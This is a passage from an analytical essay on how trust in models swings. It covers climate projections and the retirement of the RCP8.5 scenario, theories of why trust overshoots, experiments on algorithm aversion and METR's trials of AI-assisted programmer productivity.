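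As with economic models, a prediction is better evidence than an explanation found afterwards. In 2013 the IPCC predicted with high confidence that surface warming would be faster in most 15-year periods in the near future than in 1998–2012, unless a major volcano erupted. By 2021 it had very high confidence that the 1998–2012 slowdown had been temporary. The oceans gained heat throughout the slowdown, so the planet as a whole never stopped warming.

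Anyone who used these models to forecast a single decade's warming trusted them too much. Scaling the projections down by 10% was a proportionate response, but concluding that greenhouse gases had little effect was an overcorrection, because the longer record and the heat in the oceans both contradicted that conclusion.

### The "hot model" problem

Around 2019, modelling centres began releasing a new generation of models, some of which simulated far more warming than their predecessors. Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2022) reports that 18% of the new models had a climate sensitivity above 5°C. More than a quarter were more sensitive than any model in the previous generation. But a major 2020 review of evidence from measured temperatures, ancient climates and the physics of individual processes concluded that climate sensitivity was probably between 2.6°C and 4.1°C.

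Some of the extra warming came from an improvement to the models. Clouds outside the tropics contain both ice and liquid droplets. As the air warms, some of the ice turns to liquid and the clouds reflect more sunlight, which slows the warming. Older models had too little liquid in these clouds and tended to overestimate this effect. The new models simulated the droplets more realistically, which weakened the effect. Correcting one error in a model can make its overall result worse if that error was cancelling out another.

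The most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age did poorly there too. The IPCC's usual practice of averaging all models equally, which scientists called "model democracy", would still have given them the same weight as any other model. If five models had sensitivities of 2.5, 3, 3, 3.5 and 5.5°C, their average would be 3.5°C, but without the last one it would be 3.0°C.

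For its 2021 report, the IPCC gave more weight to models that matched the measured temperatures. It combined the result with a simple model based on its best estimate of climate sensitivity. This reduced projected warming in 2100 by 0.2°C to 0.7°C compared with the plain average of the models, depending on the scenario.

The correction was hard for other researchers to use, because the IPCC published corrected figures only for global temperature and sea level. Researchers studying crops or heatwaves need daily weather data for particular places, so many kept averaging the raw model results. The scientists writing for Carbon Brief suggested leaving out models with a transient response outside 1.4°C to 2.2°C, which removes 40% of them. Another option is to study what happens at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, whenever each model reaches it. The scientists did not want to discard the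 hot models altogether, because they still saw a more than 5% chance that the true sensitivity is above 5°C.

Researchers who used the raw average after 2021 trusted the models too much, since better estimates were available. Climate scientists had found the fault themselves, measured it and published a correction within about three years. But once the IPCC uses past temperatures to weight each model, a good match with those temperatures is no longer an independent test of the result.

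### RCP8.5 and its retirement

The argument over RCP8.5 is about an emissions scenario, not the physics of climate models. Researchers published it in 2011 as the highest of four standard scenarios and named it after its forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. In the scenario, coal use grows fivefold over the century and carbon dioxide emissions triple. The IPCC's best estimate in 2013 was that such emissions would warm the world by 4.3°C by the last two decades of the century.

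RCP8.5 seemed more plausible in 2011 than it does now, because global emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by almost 50%. Even then, its designers placed it at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy, so it represented a bad case. Many papers still called it "business as usual". Detlef van Vuuren, who has long helped design such scenarios, said that this was incorrect and that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome" (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, *Factcheck*).

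Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, then flattened and stayed closer to a much lower scenario. In 2017 two researchers argued that the growth in coal use that RCP8.5 assumed was exceptionally unlikely. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather, who led the test of old projections, and Glen Peters urged scientists to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one.

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, which set out the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. They left out emissions as high as those in RCP8.5, which they judged implausible because renewable energy had become cheaper, governments had adopted climate policies and recent emissions had grown more slowly. They called plausibility a subjective judgement and gave no probabilities. The most optimistic scenarios changed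 too, because emissions had not fallen fast enough to keep warming below 1.5°C throughout the century.

Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the highest scenario from each generation through the same simple climate model.

| Highest scenario | Published | Warming by 2100 (°C) | 5–95% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2000 | 4.6 | 3.5–6.1 |
| RCP8.5 | 2011 | 4.9 | 3.7–6.5 |
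| SSP5-8.5 | 2017 | 4.6 | 3.5–6.2 |
| High | 2026 | 3.3 | 2.6–4.4 |

Every row uses the same climate model, so the drop of more than 1°C comes entirely from changes in the assumed emissions. The drop is not evidence that earlier models exaggerated the effect of carbon dioxide.

Pielke sees the change as an overdue admission. In *Fool Us Once* (2026), he writes that misuse of RCP8.5 "started early and snowballed" because nobody corrected the first mistakes. In *The Retreat Continues* (2026), he argues that tens of thousands of studies need careful reconsideration.

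The climate scientist Andrew King (2026), in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, instead attributes the scenario's removal to the effects of climate action. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, take a middle position. They accept that many researchers misused the scenario, and partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built it and the climate scientists who used it. They estimate that warming in 2100 would be about 1.7°C lower under the new current-policy scenario than under RCP8.5, but attribute only about 0.7°C of that difference to real progress.

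That estimate starts from the average scenario without climate policy, which leads to about 3.5°C of warming. They acknowledge that nobody can know what would have happened without the policies and cheaper technology. But if the estimate is roughly right, more than half of the apparent improvement comes from dropping a starting point that was never likely, which supports Pielke's complaint about misuse.

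A study that used RCP8.5 to estimate how crops would fare in a world 4°C warmer may still be sound, because the harm depends on the amount of warming, not on which scenario produced it. But a study that presented the same crop losses as the expected result for the 2090s overstated the danger.

A newer dispute is about warming after 2100. In September 2026 Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote in the New York Times that worst-case warming was still possible, based partly on results for 2150. Pielke objected that the scenarios' designers had extended them past 2100 without using models of energy and policy. He also pointed out that the new High scenario reaches about the same total emissions by 2150 as RCP8.5 does by 2100.

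Hausfather argues for running the models to 2150 because warming continues as long as emissions stay above zero, and people born in the coming decades may live to see the results. These are good reasons to look that far ahead, but they do not make the extended emissions likely. Hausfather calculates a one-in-four chance that warming will pass 4°C by 2150 in the current-policy scenario. That figure accounts for uncertainty about how the climate responds, but it assumes that emissions follow the scenario's path for more than a century.

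### The political reaction in the United States

In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that criticised federal agencies for using RCP8.5. It correctly noted that scientists had warned against presenting the scenario as likely. Two months later the Energy Department published a review of climate science by five researchers the energy secretary had chosen, including Curry. The review disputed much of the mainstream account of global warming.

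Carbon Brief checked the review and found more than 100 false or misleading statements, according to its article *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026). More than 85 climate scientists also wrote a joint rebuttal. In January 2026 a judge ruled that the department had broken the law by having the group work in secret.

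The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited the review as evidence of significant scientific doubt in a draft repeal of its "endangerment finding", the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health. That finding legally required the agency to regulate the gases. When the EPA issued the final repeal in February 2026, a footnote stated that the agency was not relying on the review for any part of its decision, because of concerns that commenters had raised.

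The EPA relied mainly on legal arguments instead. It claimed that the Clean Air Act covers pollution that harms people locally or regionally, and that Congress had never clearly authorised it to regulate vehicles' greenhouse gases. It also argued that such rules were futile, citing climate modelling that it said showed that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would have an effect too small to distinguish from the margin of error. The administration was therefore willing to rely on a climate model when the result supported its policy.

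On 16 May 2026, after the new scenarios appeared, Trump wrote on social media that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues explain in their factcheck that the IPCC had made no such admission and does not design the scenarios. RCP8.5 was not a forecast, either. The New York Post, Fox News and other right-leaning outlets reported Trump's post, and many repeated the mistake about the IPCC. Trump treated a change in assumed emissions as a failure of climate science, although the researchers who made the change still expected current policies to cause 2.5–3°C of warming.

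### Does this case fit the cycle?

The political backlash does not fit a cycle in which people trust a model too much, watch it fail and then reject it. If forecast errors had caused the distrust, it should have been strongest around 2012, when the gap between models and measurements was widest, and should have eased once the slowdown ended. But the US government made its most sweeping attacks in 2025 and 2026, after the old projections had done well in the test and the IPCC had corrected for the hot models.

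Reactions also divided along party lines. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had called for an end to the use of RCP8.5 before Trump returned to office, and it celebrated the repeal of the endangerment finding. Democrats including Barack Obama and Gavin Newsom condemned it. These reactions come from politicians and campaigners, who may object to regulation whatever they think of the models, so they do not measure public trust in climate projections.

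A smaller cycle among researchers fits the boom-and-backlash pattern better. Many relied too heavily on RCP8.5 as a prediction and on the plain average of the newest models, and specialists then persuaded colleagues to change both practices. Researchers kept using the models, and in 2026 modelling centres began running the new scenarios.

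## Theories of why trust overshoots

Trust in a model can climb for years and collapse after one failure even if everyone who relies on it reasons correctly. Other theories are that people adapt to the model, that some people profit from promises about it, or that users know too little about how it works. Each theory fits some of the four cases better than others.

### Learning from rare failures

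Suppose a sound model fails in 1% of years and a fragile one in 10%. A user can't tell which kind a new model is and considers both equally likely. A sound model has a 90% chance of going ten years without a failure (0.99^10), and a fragile one has a 35% chance (0.90^10). After ten good years, the probability that the model is sound is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.35), or 72%. If the model then fails in the eleventh year, the probability drops to 21%, because a fragile model is ten times as likely to fail.

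| Evidence so far | Chance that the model is sound | Chance of failure next year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.5% |
| Ten good years | 72% | 3.5% |
| A failure in year 11 | 21% | 8.1% |
| Ten more good years | 40% | 6.4% |

Each good year multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 1.1, and each failure divides them by 10. It takes about 24 good years to make up for one failure, so it can be rational to lose trust suddenly and regain it very slowly.

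The user can reason correctly and still be wrong about a particular model. Out of 10,000 new models, half of which are sound, about 219 would work for ten years and fail in the eleventh, and 45 of those would be sound. A historian who knew which 45 were sound might accuse their users of overcorrecting, but nobody could have identified them at the time. Users can also doubt a model and still be right to keep it, for example if it has an 8.1% chance of failing next year and the alternative has a 12% chance.

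If this explanation is right, trust should swing less when results arrive often. A weather forecaster who has been right on 900 of 1,000 days and then misses one has still been right 89.9% of the time. The explanation fits investors in AAA mortgage securities much better, because they had seen few failures and then saw many at once.

The calculation assumes that every good year is a real test. If models instead fail only in crises, which come one year in ten, and a crisis causes 10% of sound models and all fragile ones to fail, the long-run failure rates are still 1% and 10%. But ten calm years then provide no evidence, so the estimated chance that the model is sound should stay at 50%. Someone who counts those years as tests will raise the estimate to 72%. When the model fails in a crisis, that person will cut it to 21%, but the correct figure is 9%, so they trust the model too much both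 before and after the failure.

Something similar happened with the mortgage ratings, which relied on correlations from years of rising house prices. The backtest at UBS was misleading in another way. From 1998 to mid-2007, the bank's losses never exceeded its VaR, although they would have exceeded an accurate 99% VaR more than 20 times. If exceedances are independent, the chance of none with an accurate model is less than one in a billion. The clean record, which may have looked reassuring, was strong evidence that the model overstated risk in calm markets and little evidence of how it would perform in a crisis.

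Rational people can also disagree about the same record. The failure in year 11 would lower one person's confidence that the model was sound from 90% to 70%, and another's from 10% to 3%. But the same evidence should move both in the same direction. American politics doesn't fit this pattern well, since the attacks on climate models intensified after the old projections had passed their test.

### Adapting to the model

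A model can also lose accuracy because people rely on it. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. Economists now call this Goodhart's law, usually shortened to the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The closely related Lucas critique concerns how people adapt to a change of policy.

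This can happen without anyone cheating. If a rating formula puts the risk of loss one percentage point too high for half of all mortgage pools and one point too low for the other half, the errors cancel out in a backtest on randomly chosen pools. Once the formula is in use, sellers find that some pools earn better ratings than they deserve, and they bring more of those to market. If they bring only those, the formula understates the risk of every pool sold by one percentage point. The backtest didn't show this error because it used pools from a time when sellers had no reason to choose them by rating.

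Trust should therefore overshoot most when a model's good record dates from before people began to rely on it, and when those people can influence its inputs. Banks had a motive to influence the inputs to their VaR models, because a lower VaR meant a lower capital requirement. But the records of the five American banks count against the simplest version of this explanation, in which banks adjusted their models to save capital. VaR should then have been too low before the crisis, but it was too high. Goodhart's law fits the mortgage securities better, since a seller could gain by designing a tranche that just qualified for an AAA rating.

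The customers who ordered DEC's computers had no reason to game XCON, and the program's rules went out of date because the products changed. People do react to climate projections, although the atmosphere doesn't. Yearley (2009), in *Sociology and Climate Change after Kyoto*, points out that if governments, companies and consumers act on a projection, the projected future may not happen. That was one reason the IPCC moved in its 2001 report from something like predictions to a range of scenarios.

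Adaptation of this kind can make a useful model look wrong. If governments cut emissions because of a projection of severe warming, the world will warm less than projected, and critics can cite the gap as an error. This problem is part of the dispute over RCP8.5.

### Selling promises

Sellers gain when customers expect a lot, and they often get paid before anyone can check the results. Competition can inflate expectations even if every seller is honest. Suppose an expert system would save a customer $4 million a year, and five companies estimate the savings at $2 million, $3 million, $4 million, $5 million and $6 million. The estimates are right on average, but the customer is likely to choose the company that estimated $6 million, and will then save $2 million a year less than expected.

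If incentives explain the overshoot, trust should overshoot most in young markets where results take years to appear, and the backlash should be strongest against products that customers bought based on promises. Expert systems fit this well, since DEC kept using XCON while buyers elsewhere gave up on programs they had never used. But incentives can't be the whole explanation, because relational databases also came with large promises and never went through a bust.

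The economic forecasting firms had the same motive to exaggerate, but their customers could check each forecast against the official figures within months. Many customers also knew they were paying for an economist's judgement. Bank traders had a different incentive, because they could earn a bonus by using a formula they didn't believe in.

Critics of climate science have made the same argument about researchers. According to Yearley, they claim that climate scientists' funding depends on the severity of the harm they warn about. But most of the old projections matched the observed warming, and the rest included some that were too warm and some that were too cool. A large bias is therefore unlikely, because pressure to exaggerate should have made most of them too warm.

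Scientists' estimates of climate sensitivity also stayed at 1.5°C to 4.5°C for two decades, while the field grew enormously. In a 1998 study that Yearley describes, van der Sluijs and colleagues thought that social factors within the field favoured continuity. One was that the range was wide enough for researchers to interpret it differently without much friction. If so, pressure towards agreement could make an estimate seem more settled than the evidence for it.

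Some people also benefit from a backlash. An economist who persuades colleagues that the old models have failed creates demand for new ones, and a company that wants fewer regulations gains if the public doubts the models behind them. These incentives may help explain why some reactions go further than the errors warrant. But a critic who stands to gain can still be right. Lucas and Sargent, for example, had a rival approach to promote, but their point about policy advice was sound.

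### Distance from the work

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) explains excess trust by people's distance from the technical work rather than by money. It draws on MacKenzie's study of nuclear missile guidance systems. The people who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions went into them. Officials who supported the missiles and used the figures, but hadn't produced them, were more certain. Supporters of bombers, the rival weapon, doubted the missiles' accuracy most. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line is high at both ends and dips in the middle, where the users are.

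In *The Golem at Large*, Collins and Pinch similarly observe that in science in general, people with more direct experience of a case are often less sure what is right. Simplified accounts make the work look tidier than it was.

If users are more confident in a model than its builders are, a boom should grow as the model spreads to people who had no part in making it. A backlash should follow when the users learn what the builders already knew. Mortgage securities fit this pattern closely, since bank modellers knew the copula's faults while investors relied on ratings based on it. XCON fits closely too, since its author admitted to having been lucky while magazines presented the program as proof of what expert systems could do.

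Some users of climate models have also claimed more than the modellers would. *Climate Models as Economic Guides*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises the report Risky Business for forecasting violent crime, deaths and property prices in individual American counties up to 2100. The report cited the amount of computing behind its results as a sign of their scientific legitimacy. Years later, the IPCC still found errors in the models' rainfall patterns.

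Macroeconomic models fit this theory less well. Two Fed chairmen, the most important potential users of the Fed's model, were among its strongest sceptics. Almost all the econometricians in Armstrong's survey had more faith in their methods than the published comparisons justified.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen raised a broader objection in 2005, after observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. She found it hard to separate producers of knowledge from its users, because many groups contribute to a climate model and a scientist who builds one part relies on others for the rest. She also disputed the assumption that producers are the best judges of their models, because some users were better than the modellers at spotting faults.

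One user told Lahsen that the developers had built themselves into a "shell" that outside ideas could not enter. In the comments on Fleck's *Trusting the Models* (2006), a blog post about her paper, Lahsen said she did not want critics to use the paper as a cheap shot at modellers. She pointed out that modellers themselves warn that a colleague who treats a model's results as real can get a bad reputation, and that scientists who work with measurements have no privileged access to reality either.

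Fleck gives an example of the slip Lahsen had in mind. Two researchers simulated the climate of the Yucatán to study droughts that may have contributed to the collapse of the Classic Maya. They wrote that their figures confirmed major rainfall shortages were a feature of the region. The figures came from the model, so they could only show that the model produced such shortages. A reader replied that the result had some support because the simulated droughts resembled those in independent records of past climate. Fleck acknowledged that the researchers discussed the model's weaknesses carefully elsewhere in the paper.

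A separate study in Sweden supports part of Lahsen's objection. For *Credulous Modellers and Suspicious Experimentalists?* (2006), Sundberg spent time in Stockholm University's meteorology department in 2003 and recorded 19 interviews. One modeller told her that a single dataset a model couldn't handle was enough to rule the model out, but she found that modellers did not reject models on such grounds in practice. When model results and measurements disagreed, they often blamed the measurements. An experimentalist complained that testing some simulations would take a million aeroplanes in the air at once.

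Modellers are sometimes right to blame the data. Instruments may record details of airborne particles that a model with grid points kilometres apart cannot represent. Faults in the measurements also explained part of the gap between climate models and observed warming after 1998. Neither Lahsen nor Sundberg compared the modellers' confidence with the accuracy of their models, so their fieldwork can show that builders sometimes doubt their models less than MacKenzie's pattern implies, but it cannot show that they trusted them too much.

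MacKenzie's pattern also combines how close people are to the technical work with whether they have other reasons to oppose it. A supporter of bombers doubted missiles partly because they were committed to another weapon, and would probably have kept doubting them after joining a missile laboratory. The same goes for politicians who reject climate models because they oppose regulation. Learning more about how a model works might correct a user's overconfidence, but it would do less to change the mind of someone who doubts the model because they oppose the policy.

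### Testing the hype cycle

The best-known account of booms and disappointments comes from Gartner, a research and consulting firm. Its "hype cycle" is a curve that rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs gradually to widespread use. Gartner (2025) says interest drops when a technology "inevitably" fails to meet unrealistic expectations. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) observe that companies are interested in the curve because it can supposedly forecast how technologies develop, which is an empirical claim that people have tested.

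The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's old charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). In a passage quoted by the writer David Gerard, Mullany concludes that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle, and that people think it does because their memory is biased.

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to widespread use. Cloud computing and social media spread without a general bust. About six in ten of the technologies that fell into the trough never recovered, including carbon nanotubes and home 3D printers.

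If "rising again" means reaching widespread use, these two estimates imply that about half of the technologies went into a trough (0.2 / 0.4). Recovery would then be far from inevitable, with about a 40% chance for a technology already in the trough.

These figures are rough. Gartner's analysts decide which technologies to include and where they sit on the curve, so the data reflect their opinions rather than sales or use. They also choose technologies that are already attracting attention, which probably makes booms look more common than they are. A technology that vanishes from the charts may have failed, or it may have become too ordinary to include. *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?* (Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the academic literature and also found flaws in how Gartner gathers its information. It called for a mathematical version of the hype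 cycle that researchers could test against data.

Even a good base rate is weak evidence about a single technology. The Economist's article suggested that AI might be fading, and noted that only about 5% of American companies used it to produce goods and services. Two years later, Gartner (2026) said investment in AI was still strong.

People keep citing the curve partly because it is useful to them. According to Gerard, advocates of failed technologies like it because it implies their success is only a matter of time. The curve also has no dates or quantities attached, so it can fit almost any outcome. Gartner's 2026 forecast that companies will cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 is more informative, because it could turn out to be wrong.

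### The selection problem

Expert systems, macroeconomic models, bank risk models and climate models are famous partly because each went through a crisis or a public fight, so they can't show how often trust in a model goes through a boom and backlash. Suppose governments and companies rely on 100 models, and ten go through this cycle. If historians write only about four of those ten, every case they describe will show the cycle, although the true rate is 10%.

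Choosing cases this way also makes it hard to identify causes. If the sellers of 90 of the 100 models promised too much, all four famous models probably had such sellers, and exaggerated promises will look like the cause of the backlash. But most of the models that nobody wrote about would have had such sellers too. This is why the comparison with relational databases is valuable.

A better sample would follow models from their adoption, before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers could list every forecasting or risk model that a set of public agencies, banks and hospitals adopted between, say, 1990 and 2000, and track each one for 20 years. The list would have to include models that worked without attracting attention and models that their owners quietly abandoned.

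For each year, the researchers would record how far people relied on the model, using measures such as how many decisions it determined or how often staff overrode it. They would compare its accuracy with a naive benchmark and with whatever people might have used instead. Before looking at the results, they would also need to define a swing, for example as a fall in reliance of at least half within three years of a failure. To count as overcorrection, the fall would have to leave people relying on something less accurate than the model.

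Such a sample would need to be large. If four of 40 models went through a swing, the estimated rate would be 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 24%. With 20 swings among 200 models, the interval would narrow to between 6% and 15%. A sample of 200 models would be less informative if most belonged to banks, because one financial crisis could discredit many of them at once.

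Hausfather and colleagues selected old published climate projections regardless of whether they had succeeded, and Armstrong gathered published comparisons of economic forecasts in a similar way. Both collections measure accuracy over many cases, but neither tracks how much people relied on the forecasts from year to year. No study seems to have measured both accuracy and reliance for a broad sample of models.

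## Experiments on trust after a machine errs

Historical records seldom show both how accurate a model was and how much people relied on it. Experimenters can measure both, because they supply the model and record every choice participants make.

### Seeing a model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read facts about real past students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each student had ranked among classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model that used the same facts.

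One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for ten more students. They earned $1 for each of those forecasts that fell within five percentile points of the truth.

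The model's forecasts were off by 22 points on average, compared with 27 for the participants' forecasts, and relying on the model would have earned participants $1.78 instead of $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. The paper's test statistics imply that the share choosing the model was up to 41 percentage points lower among people who had seen both sets of forecasts than among those who had not seen the model's.

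The drop was smaller when participants guessed how US states ranked by number of departing air passengers: at most 13 points in one experiment and 16 in a repeat with 1,036 people. Participants' errors on this task were almost twice the model's. When people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts of student success, the drop was at most 24 points.

Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model outperform the person. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform, though in one experiment the difference could have been due to chance. Seeing a person make larger mistakes than the model did not significantly reduce the share who chose the person.

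Researchers call this algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. It is a clear case of overcorrection, because the participants gave up a more accurate forecaster for a less accurate one. Seeing the model err made participants less likely to choose it, but many still did. In the larger air travel experiment, among people who expected the model to make more perfect predictions than they would, 55% of those who had seen it err still bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

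Participants also expected far too much of the model. Those who had seen no forecasts expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. Those who had seen its forecasts still expected about 15, so they overestimated its accuracy even though they had become too reluctant to use it.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but the researchers attributed it to an algorithm for some participants and to other people for the rest. They measured how far each person moved towards it:

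weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

On average, participants moved their guesses 45% of the way towards advice attributed to an algorithm and 30% of the way towards advice attributed to people. At 45%, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was then advised 163 would change the guess to 152. The gap was similar when 215 people forecast the rank of pop songs (37% against 21%) and when 286 people predicted whether someone would like a romantic partner (38% against 26%).

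Logg and colleagues studied people who had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, which may explain why the two papers seem to contradict each other. Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model or were roughly indifferent before they saw it make mistakes. Another difference is that Dietvorst's participants mostly chose between the model and themselves, and people tend to be overconfident in their own judgement. Logg and colleagues tested this with 403 people on the air travel task. Without any feedback, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

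People who give an algorithm more weight than a person may still trust it too little. In another experiment, with 671 people, the algorithm averaged the guesses of 314 people, while the human advice came from one person. Participants should have adopted the algorithm's answer almost entirely, but they moved only 34% of the way towards it.

People sometimes still trust a machine after seeing it make a mistake. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people kept preferring an expert system's advice on logic problems after it had erred. But Everett and colleagues conclude from later research that trust falls quickly after mistakes, especially on tasks that people consider easy. If so, an AI system that solves hard problems but makes mistakes on easy ones could lose more trust than its overall accuracy warrants.

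### Allowing small adjustments

People are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its answers a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) told participants a model's average error, then offered some of them limited control over its forecasts.

| Task | Participants | Chose the model if they couldn't change it | Chose the model if they could adjust each forecast slightly |
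|---|---|---|---|
| Students' test scores | 288 | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentile points) |
| States' air travel ranks | 1,040 | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks) |
| Students' test scores | 816 | 47% | 68% (by up to 2 percentile points) |

In the last experiment, 71% chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to five or ten points, so the amount of control made little difference. Those allowed to move forecasts by ten points moved them by only five on average.

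Larger changes could cancel the benefit. In the air travel experiment, another group could replace ten of the model's 20 forecasts with any numbers they liked. They chose the model 77% of the time but were no more accurate overall than people who couldn't change it. Economic forecasters ran the same risk when their add factors were too large.

### Combining the studies

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, suggest that neither aversion nor appreciation is the general rule. They report effects in standard deviations, written d. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 69% of the other group.

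*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 results from 163 studies of 82,078 people. They favoured AI (d = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they favoured humans (d = −0.50). *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) covers 440 results from 76,142 consumers and finds a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21), which has almost disappeared in recent years and is weaker in more realistic studies. Both papers measure a general preference for AI or humans, not the effect of seeing an error.

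Trust also depends on what people must do with the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* summarises a meta-analysis which found that people preferred human advice when they had to act on it, but as bystanders rated AI advice as equally valid. The cross-cultural study of moral advisers found the reverse, with people relying on AI more than their stated trust suggested.

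*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was small (0.23), but changing the setting had a larger one (0.55). One promising method is to tell users how many other people found the algorithm useful. This could persuade people to use a bad algorithm too, so it helps only when the algorithm is better.

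There is less evidence on how trust recovers. In their 2018 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 people make ten forecasts, learn how they had done and then choose a method for ten more. People who had been able to adjust the model lost less confidence in it after it erred and were more willing to keep using it. The experiment measured how much trust people kept after errors. To measure recovery, researchers would have to follow a model's users through a run of errors and then a long accurate period. They would also need to compare the recovery with a rational standard, since trust should return slowly after a rare failure.

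### Programmers who thought AI had saved them time

Participants in the forecasting experiments learned the right answer within seconds, but people at work rarely find out how long a job would have taken without the tool they used.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers completed 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. Before each task, the programmer predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

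The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

The study had only 16 programmers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown would have been far from the 20% saving the programmers thought they had made. The slowdown may not apply elsewhere, because these programmers knew their projects unusually well and more than half had never used Cursor. They also reported their own working times, although the researchers had screen recordings of much of the work.

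The programmers trusted the AI too much, at least on speed, because they could have worked without it and would have finished sooner. Months of experience barely changed their minds, whereas seeing 15 errors made many of Dietvorst's participants reluctant to use a good model. People may correct their trust too much when they can see a tool's errors, and hardly at all when they can't see the harm it does.

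### Later measurements with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they consider the results unreliable.

| Trial | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
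| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour (the first trial had paid $150). Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a programmer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If the programmer submits only the second five, the trial will find no benefit. METR (2026) therefore thinks the true savings were probably larger than it estimated.

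An outside reanalysis gives some support to this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to help substantially. The programmers seem to have been partly able to predict which tasks suited AI.

Turning down paid work is stronger evidence of reliance than a favourable opinion, but it doesn't show that the reliance is justified. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR (2026) warns that people may use AI for quick, unimportant tasks, which raises speed more than value. METR's staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew about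 the earlier trial. The sample was not representative, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

A newer design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because this pilot compared only the two models, it can't show how much time either one saves over working without AI.

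METR has also tried to measure the effect on a whole company. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

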